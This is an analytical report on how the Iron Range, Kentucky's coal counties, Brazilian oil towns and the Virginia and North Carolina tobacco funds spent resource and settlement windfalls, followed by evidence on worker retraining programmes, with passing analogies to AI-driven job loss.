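In Minnesota, Kentucky and Brazil, governments send part of the money from mines and oil fields back to the districts that produce it, where local politicians have a large say in spending it. This seems fair, because these districts lose the most when the mineral runs out. The results have mostly been disappointing. Minnesota's Iron Range has a trust fund and an agency with a few lasting successes, but the area still depends on mining. Kentucky's coal counties spent their share as it came in and had no permanent fund to draw on when the coal industry collapsed. Brazil's oil towns reported spending much more, but their residents got little for it.

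### Minnesota's tax on iron ore

The Iron Range, in northeastern Minnesota, has had mines since 1884. Its rich ore is mostly gone, and companies now dig taconite, a low-iron rock, and turn it into pellets for steel mills. They pay a production tax on each ton instead of property tax on their mines. According to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Iron Range Resources and Rehabilitation Board (IRRRB)* (2016), an evaluation of the region's development agency, this is because ore in the ground is hard to value and property tax is due even when a mine is idle, which pushes owners to dig faster.

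The production tax rate for 2025 is $3.427 a ton, according to Minnesota Department of Revenue's *What's New in Production Tax*, and it rises with inflation. The state applies it to each mine's average output over three years. Neither the price of iron nor the company's profit affects the bill, so the revenue is unusually steady. In figures from Minnesota Department of Revenue's *2024 Mining Tax Guide* (2024), taconite output fell by 28 percent between 2014 and 2016, but the production tax fell by only 13 percent. The occupation tax, which mining companies pay on their income, fell by 72 percent over the same period, then rose more than elevenfold by 2021. A government that taxes AI companies' profits should expect similar swings.

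The production tax distributed in 2024 totaled $122.6 million, including $7.8 million from the state's general budget. About half went to schools, cities, counties and property tax relief, which is reasonable for a tax that replaces property tax. The regional agency received $53.7 million and put $8.1 million of that into the trust fund. Mining companies could claim $9.1 million for investment in their own plants, slightly more than the trust fund received.

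### The agency and its trust fund

The legislature created the agency in 1941 because towns were losing jobs as the ore ran out. Now called the Department of Iron Range Resources and Rehabilitation, it serves about 155,000 people. It lends to businesses, often alongside a bank, and gives grants for sewers, broadband, housing and college courses. It also owns a ski and golf resort, Giants Ridge.

The trust fund dates from 1977. Minnesota Statutes' *Policy* dedicates the money to diversifying an area's economy when its single dominant industry shrinks and unemployment follows. The 2016 text of Minnesota Statutes' *Operation of Fund* generally limits spending to the fund's earnings until 2028, but with many exceptions. Two thirds of the agency's board could release up to a fifth of the 2002 principal, and a unanimous board could release more. The fund must also cover local property tax relief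 when the account for that relief runs short.

By 2014, after 37 years, the fund held $139 million, or about $890 for each resident. At Norway's 3 percent, that would yield $27 per person a year. In 2011 the state legislature voted to take $60 million of the savings to balance the state budget, and only the governor's veto stopped it. MPR News' *Iron Range board creates nonprofit to protect money from legislators* (2014) reports that the agency's board later approved a plan to put the money out of the legislature's reach.

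The agency itself is now drawing on the principal. The budget for the year from July 2026, in Iron Range Resources and Rehabilitation's *Meeting of the Iron Range Resources & Rehabilitation Board* (2026), takes $10.5 million of it: $6 million for housing and $4.5 million for capital projects at Giants Ridge. The same papers propose using principal for most of a $2.5 million round of public works grants. The largest grant, $1 million, is for sewers and streets in Gilbert, but ten of the 18 projects are repairs or improvements to town halls, city halls and fire halls. Town halls need upkeep, but repairing them won't diversify the economy, and townships would normally pay for it from local taxes.

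The agency's oddest proposal was to spend $2 million of the trust's principal on preparing the Hill Annex mine site. The mine closed in 1978 and became a tourist attraction and later a state park, but the state removed its park status in 2024 so that a company could mine the waste piles and tailings. The law allows the spending because minerals are among the industries the fund may promote, but the proposal would use a fund meant for the decline of mining to restart mining.

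Recent mine layoffs are a reason to spend now. Steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs idled one mine and part of another in 2025, laying off about 630 workers. In Iron Range Resources and Rehabilitation's *The Ranger* (2026), the agency's commissioner reported further layoffs. The fund was meant for this kind of emergency. New housing may also help local employers recruit, but new equipment at a ski resort seems less likely to help a laid-off miner.

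### Loans without job targets

The Legislative Auditor examined 16 of the agency's loans, 15 of which had a target for new jobs in the contract or application. Two companies were on course to meet their targets and seven had missed them. The other six still had time, although four of them were reporting falling staff numbers. The sample probably makes the programme look worse than it was, because the auditor chose seven of the loans for being prominent or for ending in forgiveness, default or a write-off.

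The more serious finding was that the agency could not tell how its loans had done overall. Its database dated from 1987, had no field for jobs and used codes that no one on staff understood. The agency e-mailed borrowers once a year to ask about their employment but did not check the answers, and nearly one company in five did not reply. Ten loan contracts required no new jobs, although the companies had forecast them in their applications. Even when a contract did require jobs, the agency sometimes relaxed the terms. It lowered one call centre's threshold for partial loan forgiveness from 70 employees to 50, reasoning that fewer jobs were better than a default.

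The agency also didn't ask whether companies needed the money. When the auditor asked a few borrowers, one said it would have gone ahead on a different scale, and another said it would have done the same project with other funds. Loans like these substitute for private money.

Giants Ridge was the most expensive case. From 2006 to 2014 the agency spent $17.4 million covering its operating losses, $6.7 million on improvements and $19.8 million on old debt. The total was about $280 per resident. The agency had bought the resort in 1984 to attract businesses and improve local life, but had never set targets for measuring whether it did.

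CBS News reported that the commissioner at the time accepted that the agency had to track its results better. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Iron Range Resources and Rehabilitation Board* (2018) found new systems for managing loans and grants, as well as revised guidelines that made job creation an explicit purpose of the loans. A 2017 law also reduced the power of the board, which consists of state legislators, mostly from the area. The auditor had warned that legislators' control of an executive agency's spending might violate the state constitution. The commissioner can now spend trust money after consulting the board, but the board must still approve the yearly budget.

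Better records have not yet led to better public measures. In its 2025 budget profile, Iron Range Resources and Rehabilitation lists its results as 419 businesses and grantees served, $111.4 million invested and $717.5 million in total project costs. All three figures would rise if the agency spent more, even on poor projects. Individual applications do include job forecasts. In May 2026 the agency proposed lending $260,000 of trust money to a brewery in the town of Ely, which also has a $300,000 grant from the agency and expects to create six full-time and 12 part-time jobs. Tourists will buy some of the beer, but the brewery will probably also take some sales from other bars in Ely.

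### One project that failed and one that lasted

In 2004 the agency lent $8 million to Excelsior Energy, a start-up that planned to build a power plant on the Iron Range that would turn coal into gas before burning it. The loan was larger than the agency's total lending in either 2012 or 2013. The company never built the plant. The project needed a buyer for its expensive electricity, and a regional agency could not provide one.

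A smaller project also failed, but its factory was useful to another company, whereas Excelsior's plans were not. The agency lent $1.5 million in 2010 to Silicon Energy, which opened a solar panel factory in the town of Mountain Iron, and lent it more in 2015. The company failed, but in 2018 the Canadian manufacturer Heliene started making panels in the same building and later expanded.

The agency's best-documented success is Iron Range Engineering, a degree programme that started in 2009. Students work on projects for companies and earn a bachelor's degree from Minnesota State University, Mankato. The programme has 360 graduates, including 50 in the past year. The agency first paid $1 million a year, but its grant fell to $350,000 for the academic year that ended in 2026, or about $7,000 for each recent graduate, and will be $300,000 for the next. The programme has needed less support as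 it has found other income, as a lasting programme should. But only 50 of its 157 students come from northern Minnesota, and the agency doesn't report how many graduates stay there to work.

### The Iron Range today

Mining accounted for about 8 percent of the area's jobs in 2014 but 18 percent of its wages, so a mining job paid more than twice the local average. Few employers the agency could attract would match that. The auditor compared employment in the area with employment in the rest of Minnesota outside the Twin Cities of Minneapolis and St Paul.

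| Change in employment, 2000–2014 | Iron Range service area | Minnesota outside the Twin Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | −18% | −16% |
| Manufacturing | −37% | −18% |
| Hotels and restaurants | −8% | +10% |
| Professional and technical services | 0% | +30% |
| Health care and social assistance | +30% | +38% |
| Finance and insurance | +50% | +19% |

Finance grew quickly, although it employed only 1,900 people. The agency had put a lot of money into manufacturing and tourism, and both did worse than elsewhere. The comparison is a little harsh, because most of rural Minnesota never had to replace a mining industry. The area might also have done worse without the agency, but the figures contain no evidence that the agency changed the region's course.

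The area's population has fallen from about 156,500 in 2014 to about 155,100 now, while the state's has grown. Taconite output fell from 39 million tons in 2014 to 35 million in 2023. The agency depends on mining too, since the production tax supplies 57 percent of the new money in its 2027 budget. If the mines close, it will have less to spend when the region needs it most.

### Kentucky: coal money for ordinary services

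Kentucky has taxed coal since 1972, at 4.5 percent of its value since the mid-1970s. Revenue therefore falls when either the price or the output falls, and Kentucky lacks the three-year average that protects Minnesota.

For the first few years, the state government kept nearly all the money. Coal counties complained that the state kept the revenue while they were left with damaged roads and dying towns. In 1980 the legislature created a Local Government Economic Assistance Fund for them, and in 1992 it added a Local Government Economic Development Fund, meant for new industry. By about 2000 the formula gave half the tax to the coal counties through these two funds. The tax raised the most in the year to June 2012, $298 million, which the formula would have divided as follows.

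| Recipient | Share | Amount from $298 million | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| State general fund | 50% | $149 million | Schools, health care, prisons and other services across Kentucky |
| Assistance fund | 15% | $45 million | Coal roads and local services such as police and ambulances |
| Development fund | 35% | $104 million | Industrial development in coal counties |

Even on paper, nearly two thirds of the tax paid for ordinary services and roads. The rest did not all go to industry. Before the counties received their shares, legislators took out money for scholarships, drug enforcement and payments on water and sewer bonds. They also listed projects for each county in the state budget, often ones with little connection to new industry, such as fire trucks, parks and community centres. Many were worth having, but counties still had to pay running costs such as fire crews' wages. In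 2012 the legislature gave $2.5 million of coal money to plan the renovation of Rupp Arena, a basketball stadium in Lexington, outside the coalfields.

The development fund built industrial parks, several of them on flattened former mines. Some attracted factories and call centres, while others stayed largely empty for years. The parks solved the shortage of flat land, but they were far from big customers, and the area had few workers with factory experience.

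Coal then collapsed because power stations switched to cheap natural gas and eastern Kentucky's remaining seams were thin and expensive to mine. Mining jobs there fell from more than 13,000 in 2011 to about 4,000 five years later. Revenue from the tax fell from $121 million in the year to June 2016 to $59 million in the year to June 2020. Even if the state had returned all of the 2020 revenue to the counties, they would have received less than half of their 2012 formula share.

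The counties had been using severance money for recurring expenses. As it disappeared, they laid off workers, cut services and looked for new taxes on payrolls and insurance, which fell on people who were already losing their jobs. In February 2019 the sheriff of Martin County, on the West Virginia border, announced that his office had run out of money for patrols and advised residents to lock their doors and load their guns. The county's water system was also failing, losing more than half of its treated water to leaks. During the good years the county had spent millions of dollars of coal money on a new government building.

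A modest savings rule would have made a large difference. Suppose Kentucky had saved $40 million a year, in constant dollars, for the 35 years to 2012, which is less than a fifth of what the tax usually raised. At 4 percent a year after inflation, the savings would have grown to about $2.9 billion:

40 million × (1.04³⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 2.9 billion

Four percent of that is about $118 million a year, twice what the tax raised in 2020. Advocates in the region proposed such a permanent fund more than once during the boom, but legislators preferred to spend the money.

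### Brazil: what oil royalties bought

The evidence from Minnesota and Kentucky can't show what would have happened without the money. Brazil's offshore oil provides better evidence on this question because the country's rules give some towns a windfall largely by accident. Petrobras, the national oil company, pays royalties on its output. For an offshore field, officials extend municipal boundaries out to sea and pay the municipalities that face the field. Under a 1997 law, those municipalities can receive about 2.6 percent of the oil's value, so a field producing a billion reais of oil a year can bring 26 million reais to a few towns. A town's share depends on where the oil lies and the shape of the coast, not on how well the mayor runs the town.

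Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, used these differences to compare municipalities with more and less oil. They first checked whether oil affected local economies directly, for example through rig workers' wages. Offshore oil had no effect on the size or make-up of the rest of a municipality's economy, so any change it made to residents' lives probably came through the municipal government. Onshore oil had only modest effects on the make-up of the local economy.

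Municipal revenue rose with oil output, mainly because of royalties, and reported spending on public goods and services rose with it. Caselli and Michaels compared those accounts with surveys and administrative records of what residents received. Social transfers, public services, infrastructure and household income had improved much less than the reported spending implied, and perhaps not at all.

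Caselli and Michaels attribute at least part of the gap to corruption. Using Brazilian news reports and federal police data, they found that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of services, because allegations are not convictions, and journalists and police may look harder at a town that has suddenly become rich. The effect also appears only where output was very large, so it can't explain much of the gap in towns with moderate royalties. Waste, overpriced contracts and unnecessary jobs could also produce the gap without anyone breaking the law.

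Campos dos Goytacazes, in Rio de Janeiro state, received more royalties than almost any other municipality. In 2008 a federal police operation against fraud in the city's public contracts led a court to temporarily remove the mayor from office. After the oil price fell in 2014, the city borrowed against royalties it had not yet received, much as Nauru had borrowed against its phosphate savings. Maricá, another town in the state, has since set up a savings fund and pays many of its residents a basic income, so local governments there can choose to save.

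### Who decides, and who checks

Giving money to Brazilian municipalities has sometimes worked. The economists Stephan Litschig and Kevin Morrison studied federal grants in the early 1980s, which jumped when a municipality's population passed certain thresholds. Towns just above a threshold spent about 20 percent more per person than towns just below it. Years later their literacy rates were about 4 percentage points higher, and their poverty rates about 4 points lower. These were poor places that lacked basic schooling, and a small administration could handle a 20 percent increase, whereas royalties could raise a town's income by far more.

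Size also seems to have mattered in Peru, where Norman Loayza and colleagues at the World Bank found that many municipalities could not spend all the investment money they received during a mining boom, mainly because of the size of their budgets and their weak administrative capacity. In Brazil, Fernanda Brollo and colleagues used similar population thresholds for a later period and found that larger federal grants led to more corruption and to less educated candidates running against the mayor.

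The Iron Range handles this problem better than the other two places because its towns share an agency. A township of a few hundred people can't employ someone to judge a business plan, but the agency has loan officers, and a committee of outside bankers and investors reviews its loans. It can also work across town boundaries. The agency learned that Chisholm's school district was planning a bus garage while the city planned a public works building, and it brought them together. Sharing a site will cut the cost of the garage from $2.5 million to $1.3 million. In Kentucky, each county and its legislators mostly pursued their own projects, though several counties shared industrial parks.

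Minnesota also has an independent auditor who publicly identified the agency's failures, and legislators then changed the law. Kentucky's listed projects rarely had their results publicly checked in this way. In Brazil, federal police sometimes began investigating before anyone had compared the accounts with the services delivered.

But shared expertise helps only if there is enough of it. The Iron Range agency's spending rose from $73.7 million in 2022 to $115.1 million in 2024, although it passed about a third of the 2024 total straight on to others. Over the same period, its staff grew from the equivalent of about 42 full-time employees to 43.

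## The US tobacco settlement: compensation and redevelopment from one source of money

In 1998 four of the largest US cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states an estimated $200 billion over 25 years, and to keep paying after that. This was a windfall, like the oil and mineral revenue in the earlier cases, although it came from a legal settlement. Most states put much of it into their ordinary budgets. North Carolina and Virginia each reserved half for regions that had depended on tobacco. Virginia used its half to compensate tobacco growers and to redevelop their region, and the compensation worked better. By 2013 growers and landowners had received the full amount that the state calculated they had lost. The redevelopment money paid for a useful broadband network and helped bring in some employers, but after eleven years the region was as far behind the rest of Virginia as before.

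### A settlement without spending rules

The states had sued the companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. Under the agreement, each state gets a fixed share of a yearly payment. The payment rises with inflation or by 3 percent, whichever is greater, and falls when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. Shames (2007) reported in *Tobacco Settlement*, Senate testimony from the federal audit agency (the GAO), that analysts expected smoking to decline by nearly 2 percent a year. On those assumptions, payments would have grown by about 1 percent a year, but Americans have since given up cigarettes much faster.

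The agreement did not limit how states could use the money. Legislators in 30 states passed laws restricting its use and voters in six states approved limits, but legislatures can change their own laws. Between 2000 and 2005, the states allocated their receipts mainly as follows.

| Purpose | Amount (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | $16.8 | 30.0% |
| Budget shortfalls | $12.8 | 22.9% |
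| General purposes | $4.0 | 7.1% |
| Infrastructure | $3.4 | 6.0% |
| Education | $3.1 | 5.5% |
| Repaying bonds backed by the settlement | $3.0 | 5.4% |
| Preventing and reducing smoking | $1.9 | 3.5% |
| Economic development in tobacco regions | $1.5 | 2.7% |
| Budget reserves | $0.8 | 1.4% |
| Payments to tobacco growers | $0.5 | 0.9% |

Some of the health spending probably replaced money states would have spent anyway, because it included Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, which states already had to help fund. The share that went to budget shortfalls depended on how much states needed cash. It was 44 percent in 2004, after a recession had cut tax revenue, and 4 percent in 2005.

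### Selling future payments for cash

Fifteen states sold future payments, raising about $16 billion of the $52.6 billion that states received in those years. In a typical sale, the state sets up a special corporation that issues bonds and gives the state the cash. The corporation then collects the state's yearly payments from the cigarette makers and uses them to repay the bonds. By 2005, Shames reports, California, Rhode Island, South Carolina and Wisconsin were using their entire yearly payments to repay bondholders, and New Jersey was using nearly all of its.

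Selling can still make sense because investors take on the risk that people will smoke less or that the companies will dispute what they owe. In 2006 several companies cut their payments by about $800 million, arguing that the settlement had cost them market share. A state that sells its claim makes its savings safer if it invests the proceeds in a mix of shares and bonds, but if it uses them to close a budget gap, it spends decades of income at once. A government with a contract for yearly payments from a data centre owner would face the same choice.

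### North Carolina's endowment outside the budget

North Carolina, the largest tobacco-growing state, created the Golden LEAF Foundation in 1999 and assigned it half of the state's settlement payments. The other half went to a trust fund for tobacco farmers and workers and to health programmes. Golden LEAF is a nonprofit corporation outside the state government, although the governor and legislative leaders appoint its board. It invested much of its early income and makes grants to colleges, local governments and charities. It has awarded more than $1 billion and still has an endowment of about $1 billion.

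This structure protected the foundation's endowment better than its incoming payments. Legislators diverted some of those payments during budget shortages, and in 2013 they moved the settlement money into the general budget. They now grant the foundation much less than its original half share, but they have left the endowment alone.

The foundation's most promising grants paid for training. In 2003 it committed more than $60 million to teach people to work in factories that make medicines and vaccines. The money built a practice plant at North Carolina State University and paid for courses at another university and at community colleges. Drug companies have since opened or expanded many factories in the state, some in former tobacco counties such as Wilson and Johnston. However, the industry was already growing in the state, close to three large research universities, and might have expanded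 without the grants.

Golden LEAF also pays for water lines, industrial sites and rural broadband. Its largest grant, $100 million in 2008, paid for a factory in the eastern town of Kinston, where the aircraft parts maker Spirit AeroSystems promised about 1,000 jobs. The company was well short of that number for years. The factory has lasted, and Airbus took it over in late 2025.

### What compensation did for Virginia's growers

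Virginia gave half of its settlement payments to a new state body, the Tobacco Indemnification and Community Revitalization Commission. Its first job was to compensate growers. Since the 1930s the federal government had limited how many pounds of tobacco each farm could sell. Landowners could use this quota themselves or rent it to another farmer, and some retired farmers lived partly on the rent. When cigarette makers bought less American tobacco in the late 1990s, the government cut the quotas, which reduced both the owners' rental income and the growers' sales.

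The commission compared each year's quota with the average for 1995 to 1998 and paid $12 for each pound lost, split between the grower and the quota owner, according to the Virginia Tobacco Commission's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2008* (2008). It put the total loss at $479 million, which at $12 a pound is about 40 million pounds, or 40 percent of the state's original quota. The commission provided $309 million of this and other sources $170 million, according to the Tobacco Region Revitalization Commission's *Annual Report 2024* (2024). The commission counted losses only down to 2002 quota levels because a separate federal buyout, which ended the quota system in 2004, paid for the remaining quota.

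Most payments were modest. In the year to June 2008 the commission processed more than 46,500 claims and paid $19.2 million, or about $410 per claim. It reports that many growers used the money to pay off debt and keep their farms going while they switched to other crops, but it doesn't say how many. Payments were also slow, with some families waiting until 2013 for their final payments for losses suffered more than ten years earlier.

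The programme was still one of the better cushions among these funds. It had a definite goal, met it in full and then ended. It also let people decide what to do next, and many of them stopped growing tobacco. The number of US tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007, a period when growers were receiving money from both the state payments and the federal buyout.

The programme worked partly because the government had a record of each farm's quota, so growers could easily prove their losses. People who sorted tobacco in warehouses or worked in the region's textile mills had no quota and got nothing from this programme. Young people who miss out on a first job because of AI would have no recorded loss either.

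### How Virginia spent the redevelopment money

The commission was also responsible for revitalizing the tobacco region, which it defined as 41 counties and cities in southern and southwestern Virginia. About 1.06 million people lived there in 2010. Tobacco was only one of the region's problems. Textile and furniture factories were also closing, and coal mining was shrinking.

In 2005 and 2007 the state sold about 25 years of the commission's future payments for $1 billion and put the cash into an endowment. The commission spent it quickly. State law let the commission spend the endowment's investment income and withdraw up to 10 percent of the principal each year, or 15 percent with a two-thirds vote. JLARC's *Review of the Tobacco Indemnification and Community Revitalization Commission* (2011), a study by the state legislature's audit body, found that the commission had taken the full 15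 percent in five of eight years.

With the income gone as well, the endowment had little chance to recover. If it lost 15 percent of its principal every year, it would have about a tenth left after 14 years:

0.85¹⁴ ≈ 0.10

A 4 percent payout on the original $1 billion would have been $40 million a year. After the 2007 sale, the commission awarded an average of $93 million a year.

A panel led by a former governor, Gerald Baliles, reviewed the commission in 2008, when it had spent more than $400 million on redevelopment. The panel found that the region's population was still falling and wages still lagged behind the rest of the state. It called poor educational attainment "still endemic", in a passage quoted by Bacon's Rebellion, a Virginia opinion site. The panel advised the commission to stop making grants below $100,000 and to invest more in education, which it considered more important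 for the region's future than roads, pipes or industrial parks.

By 2011 the commission had awarded $756 million through 1,368 grants. Nearly two thirds of the money was for construction and infrastructure, including $155 million for industrial parks and $125 million for broadband. JLARC compared the region with the state as a whole.

| Measure | Tobacco region | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 2000 | 3.8% | 2.3% |
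| Unemployment, March 2011 | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Income per person, 2009 | $29,008 | $44,057 |
| Residents below the poverty line | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Adults over 25 with a high school diploma | 74% | 86% |

Income per person had stayed between 63 and 67 percent of the state average since 2000. Eighteen of the 41 counties and cities lost population between 2000 and 2010, and Danville, Martinsville and Buchanan County each lost more than a tenth of their residents.

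The small scale of the spending partly explains these figures. Spread over 11 years, $756 million is about $65 per resident a year, or 0.2 percent of the region's economy. Two national recessions occurred in that time, and grant recipients had not yet spent 30 percent of the money. But the commission also chose many of its projects badly.

### Weak choices and a fraud

The commission had 31 members, including ten state legislators, and the law required only two of the 31 to have relevant qualifications. Its staff couldn't reject an application, however weak, and members voted on most grants in batches. The commission divided the southern counties' main development money according to how much tobacco each place had grown in 1998, so four places received two thirds of it. The commission had a strategic plan, but one employee told JLARC that it was so broad that "almost anything can be justified."

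The commission's policy discouraged grants for purely local amenities, but the commission still paid for museums, farmers' markets and community centres. In 2008 its largest award in the southwest was $6.15 million for a centre to promote local crafts. It also gave $400,000 to Virginia Intermont College, which closed six years later. Its largest single award, in 2010, was $25 million for a medical school that never opened. The college behind the school had predicted that it would add 20,000 jobs by 2035.

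The commission had documented results for only 11 percent of its spending. Most of that went to local governments as grants for companies that promised to hire. JLARC could assess 126 of these grants, worth $23.5 million. The companies had promised 13,040 jobs and delivered 7,142. The grants cost about $3,300 per job delivered, but other public funds often contributed, and some companies might have come without a grant. JLARC estimated that the region's unemployment rate would have been 1.4 percentage points higher without these jobs. This estimate assumes that none of the jobs would have existed without the grants and that everyone who held one would otherwise have been unemployed.

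Some of the jobs also didn't last. By 2006, a call centre in Henry County had filled the 500 jobs it promised, but in 2011 its owner announced that it would close, with the loss of 631 jobs. A more expensive grant in 2010 offered $4.8 million towards a Microsoft data centre in Mecklenburg County that was to employ 50 people, or $96,000 per job.

One of the commission's own members also defrauded it. In 2001 it granted $5 million for adult literacy to a foundation created by the member, John W. Forbes II, who was then the state's finance secretary. The commission paid the money in advance, as it did with all grants at the time. Forbes spent about $4 million of it on himself, pleaded guilty in 2010 and received a ten-year prison sentence, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Va. finance chief gets 10 years for wire fraud*. In 2002, long before the fraud came to light, the commission began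 paying most grants only after it received invoices. This made theft harder, but it didn't show whether a project was worth its cost. JLARC found that staff spent less than 5 percent of their time visiting projects.

### The 2015 reform

Four years later the legislature adopted many of JLARC's recommendations in the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 399* (2015). The main changes were:

- An outside financial manager must report in writing on whether a project is viable before the commission makes a grant.
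- Economic development grants need an equal contribution from other sources, although two thirds of the members can vote to accept less.
- Applicants must give starting figures, expected results and the method behind their forecasts.
- The commission must rewrite its strategic plan at least every two years and publish a database of every award, with its expected and actual results.
- Withdrawals from the endowment's principal above 6 percent a year need a two-thirds vote, and withdrawals above 10 percent need three quarters.

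The legislature was less willing to change who makes the decisions. JLARC had outlined a 19-member commission, but the law only cut the membership from 31 to 28 and kept all ten legislators. It did require 13 members to have experience in business, finance, economic development or education. The withdrawal rule is also still loose. Investment income leaves the endowment too, so taking 6 percent of the principal every year would halve it in about 11 years. The poorest counties are likely to find it hardest to raise their share under the matching requirement.

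### Whether either fund changed its region

The Tobacco Region Revitalization Commission, as the body is now called, says it has awarded $1.5 billion in 25 years and helped attract more than 21,000 jobs. It also says the region is better off than when it started and that wages in southwestern Virginia are growing faster than the state average. These claims may be true, but unemployment has fallen across the United States since 2011, and the job count includes jobs at employers that had other reasons to come. In JLARC's survey, 90 percent of local economic development officials said conditions would be worse without the commission's money. These officials know the area well, but many of them worked for governments that received commission grants.

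Broadband is the most convincing example of lasting capacity. The commission spent more than $150 million on it and reports 3,000 miles of fibre-optic lines and more than 71,000 connected homes and businesses. Private companies would probably have built much less in thinly populated counties, and the network remains useful as employers come and go. Scholarships are harder to assess because graduates can leave. Students from the southern counties had to repay their awards if they didn't return there to work, while students from the southwest received grants without that condition. Comparing the two programmes could have shown whether the condition kept graduates in the region, but JLARC found that the commission tracked return rates only for the southern one.

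Industrial sites take a long time to produce jobs. The commission first funded a large site at Berry Hill, near Danville, in 2008, and has since awarded it more than $60 million in grants and loans. In November 2024, the battery component maker Microporous announced a factory there with more than 2,000 jobs. If the jobs arrive, it would be the region's largest development project so far.

A better test would compare the region with similar places that got no money, and Virginia has some. JLARC noted that the commission's boundaries leave out nearby areas with the same economic problems because their tobacco business had disappeared before 1998. But its review compared the region only with the whole state, which includes the wealthy suburbs of Washington. North Carolina has fewer such places because Golden LEAF makes grants across most of the state's rural areas. The foundation says its grants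 helped create more than 60,000 jobs, but that figure has the same weakness as Virginia's. Neither fund has shown that its region grew faster than it would have without the money.

In 2011 JLARC expected Virginia to finish repaying the bonds in 2032. The commission will then receive yearly settlement payments again, but there will be far fewer smokers than when the state sold its claim.

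## What retraining, wage insurance and regional investment have achieved

Virginia's and North Carolina's tobacco funds could not show how their regions would have fared without the money. Economists have better comparisons for the kinds of programme these funds pay for. Training built around one industry's vacancies has raised low-paid people's earnings by 15 percent or more for up to ten years, but the best programmes turn most applicants away. General federal training has raised earnings much less. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, has helped older workers return to work sooner. Regional subsidies have had lasting effects mainly where they brought in firms that attracted other firms.

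### General federal training

The main US programme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014, funds job centres, career advice and training. About 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers, which cost $500 million in total, or roughly $2,500 each. They choose from more than 75,000 courses without comparable data on how earlier students fared.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined 23 million completed spells in WIOA programmes since 2017. Only about 5 percent included training, and the rest consisted of lighter help, such as job matching. Among participants whose jobs were recorded, 45 percent returned to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation. Trainees did better on pay, with three quarters earning more afterwards, even after inflation. But only 39 percent moved to work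 with fewer routine mental tasks, and the most common new job was driving a heavy truck.

The pay gains probably overstate what the training did, because people tend to enrol after their earnings have fallen. A warehouse worker who normally earns $8,000 a quarter might earn only $5,000 just before enrolling. A return to $8,000 then looks like a 60 percent gain, even if it would have happened without the training. Economists call the drop before enrolment the Ashenfelter dip. Jacobs and Canedy also had to leave out people who found no job, which makes the results look better still. Randomised trials avoid both problems, and Jacobs and Canedy report that past trials of federal training found no significant improvement in employment or earnings.

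Apprenticeships had the highest success rate in their data. An apprentice already has an employer, so nobody has to guess which skills will be in demand. But apprenticeships made up only 2 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24, and part of their advantage may come from which applicants employers choose.

### Training for one industry's vacancies

Sectoral training programmes prepare people for jobs that employers in one well-paid industry need to fill. Staff ask those employers what they need and design a course around it. They also help trainees with interviews, childcare or transport, and often stay in touch after they start work. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised trials with 6,465 participants in all. Applicants who passed a screening entered a lottery for places. Those who missed out could still take other courses, so the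 trials measured what the programmes added to the training already available.

The table compares the earnings of applicants who won and lost lotteries for places in three of the most successful programmes and one that failed. The later results for Year Up come from Fein and Dastrup's *Benefits That Last* (2022). Those for Per Scholas and Project QUEST come from two reviews by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) and *Project QUEST* (2024).

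| Programme | People in trial | Training | Gain in second year | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up, several US cities | Over 2,500, aged 18–24 | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, mostly in IT and finance | 39% | 28% after seven years |
| Per Scholas, New York | 690 | 15 weeks, for IT jobs | 26% | About 15% on average over ten years |
| Project QUEST, San Antonio | 410 | One to three years at college, for health care jobs | Slight loss, as most were still studying | 15–20% in years 9 to 14 |
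| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | 479 | 5 to 12 weeks, for pest control and environmental clean-up | Little or none | None detected after seven years |

Project QUEST's gain was worth about $6,000 a year, but the estimates for years 13 and 14 were too imprecise to rule out chance. Per Scholas and St. Nick's were two of the four organisations in the WorkAdvance trial, which tested the same model in different places. The other two, in Ohio and Oklahoma, had smaller early gains. By the seventh year, only Per Scholas still had a statistically significant gain, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

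WorkAdvance raised earnings mainly by getting people into better jobs. In the second and third years, people who won a place in the program worked only 5 percent more quarters than those who didn't, but earned 13 percent more. Per Scholas raised the share of people working in IT from 18 to 60 percent, and IT paid much better than their other options. St. Nick's also got more people into its chosen industry, but that industry paid about the same as the jobs they would have found anyway. Training people to fill employers' vacancies is therefore not enough unless the jobs pay well.

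Katz and colleagues suggest that employers hold back on valuable training because trained workers can leave for a competitor, which then gets the benefit for free. Low-paid workers often can't afford the courses themselves. These are good reasons to spend public money on skills that many firms use, but weaker ones for paying a single company to train its own staff.

Copying the model has proved difficult. Katz and colleagues describe three later trials of six-to-eight-month health care courses, which found no detectable earnings gains within three years. The people who won a place received little more training than those who lost, and the courses prepared them for lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did. A longer programme at a community college in Arizona produced many more qualifications but no detectable rise in earnings by the third year. ACF's *Career Pathways Long-term Outcomes Study*,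 from the federal agency that funded many of these trials, reports that after six years three programmes had increased college credentials but only one had raised earnings. A fund that counts certificates could therefore report success even if its training did not raise earnings.

Reviewers also disagree about the best programmes. A US Department of Education review service credited Project QUEST and Year Up with only one or two gains each and found no benefit, or harm, on most other measures. A response published by Brookings argued that some of the service's rules were arbitrary and that it had left out later, more favourable results. The long-run earnings figures support that response, at least for Year Up, whose trial was large and covered several cities.

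### Screening and scale

Per Scholas looks for people who can finish the course but could not easily find a good job without it. Its applicants needed a high school diploma or equivalent, and the WorkAdvance programmes also tested reading and maths and, in some cases, required a drug test. MDRC, the research organisation that ran the trial, reported that only about one in five applicants passed the screening. The trials measured the benefit to applicants who passed, and nobody knows how much the rejected applicants would have gained.

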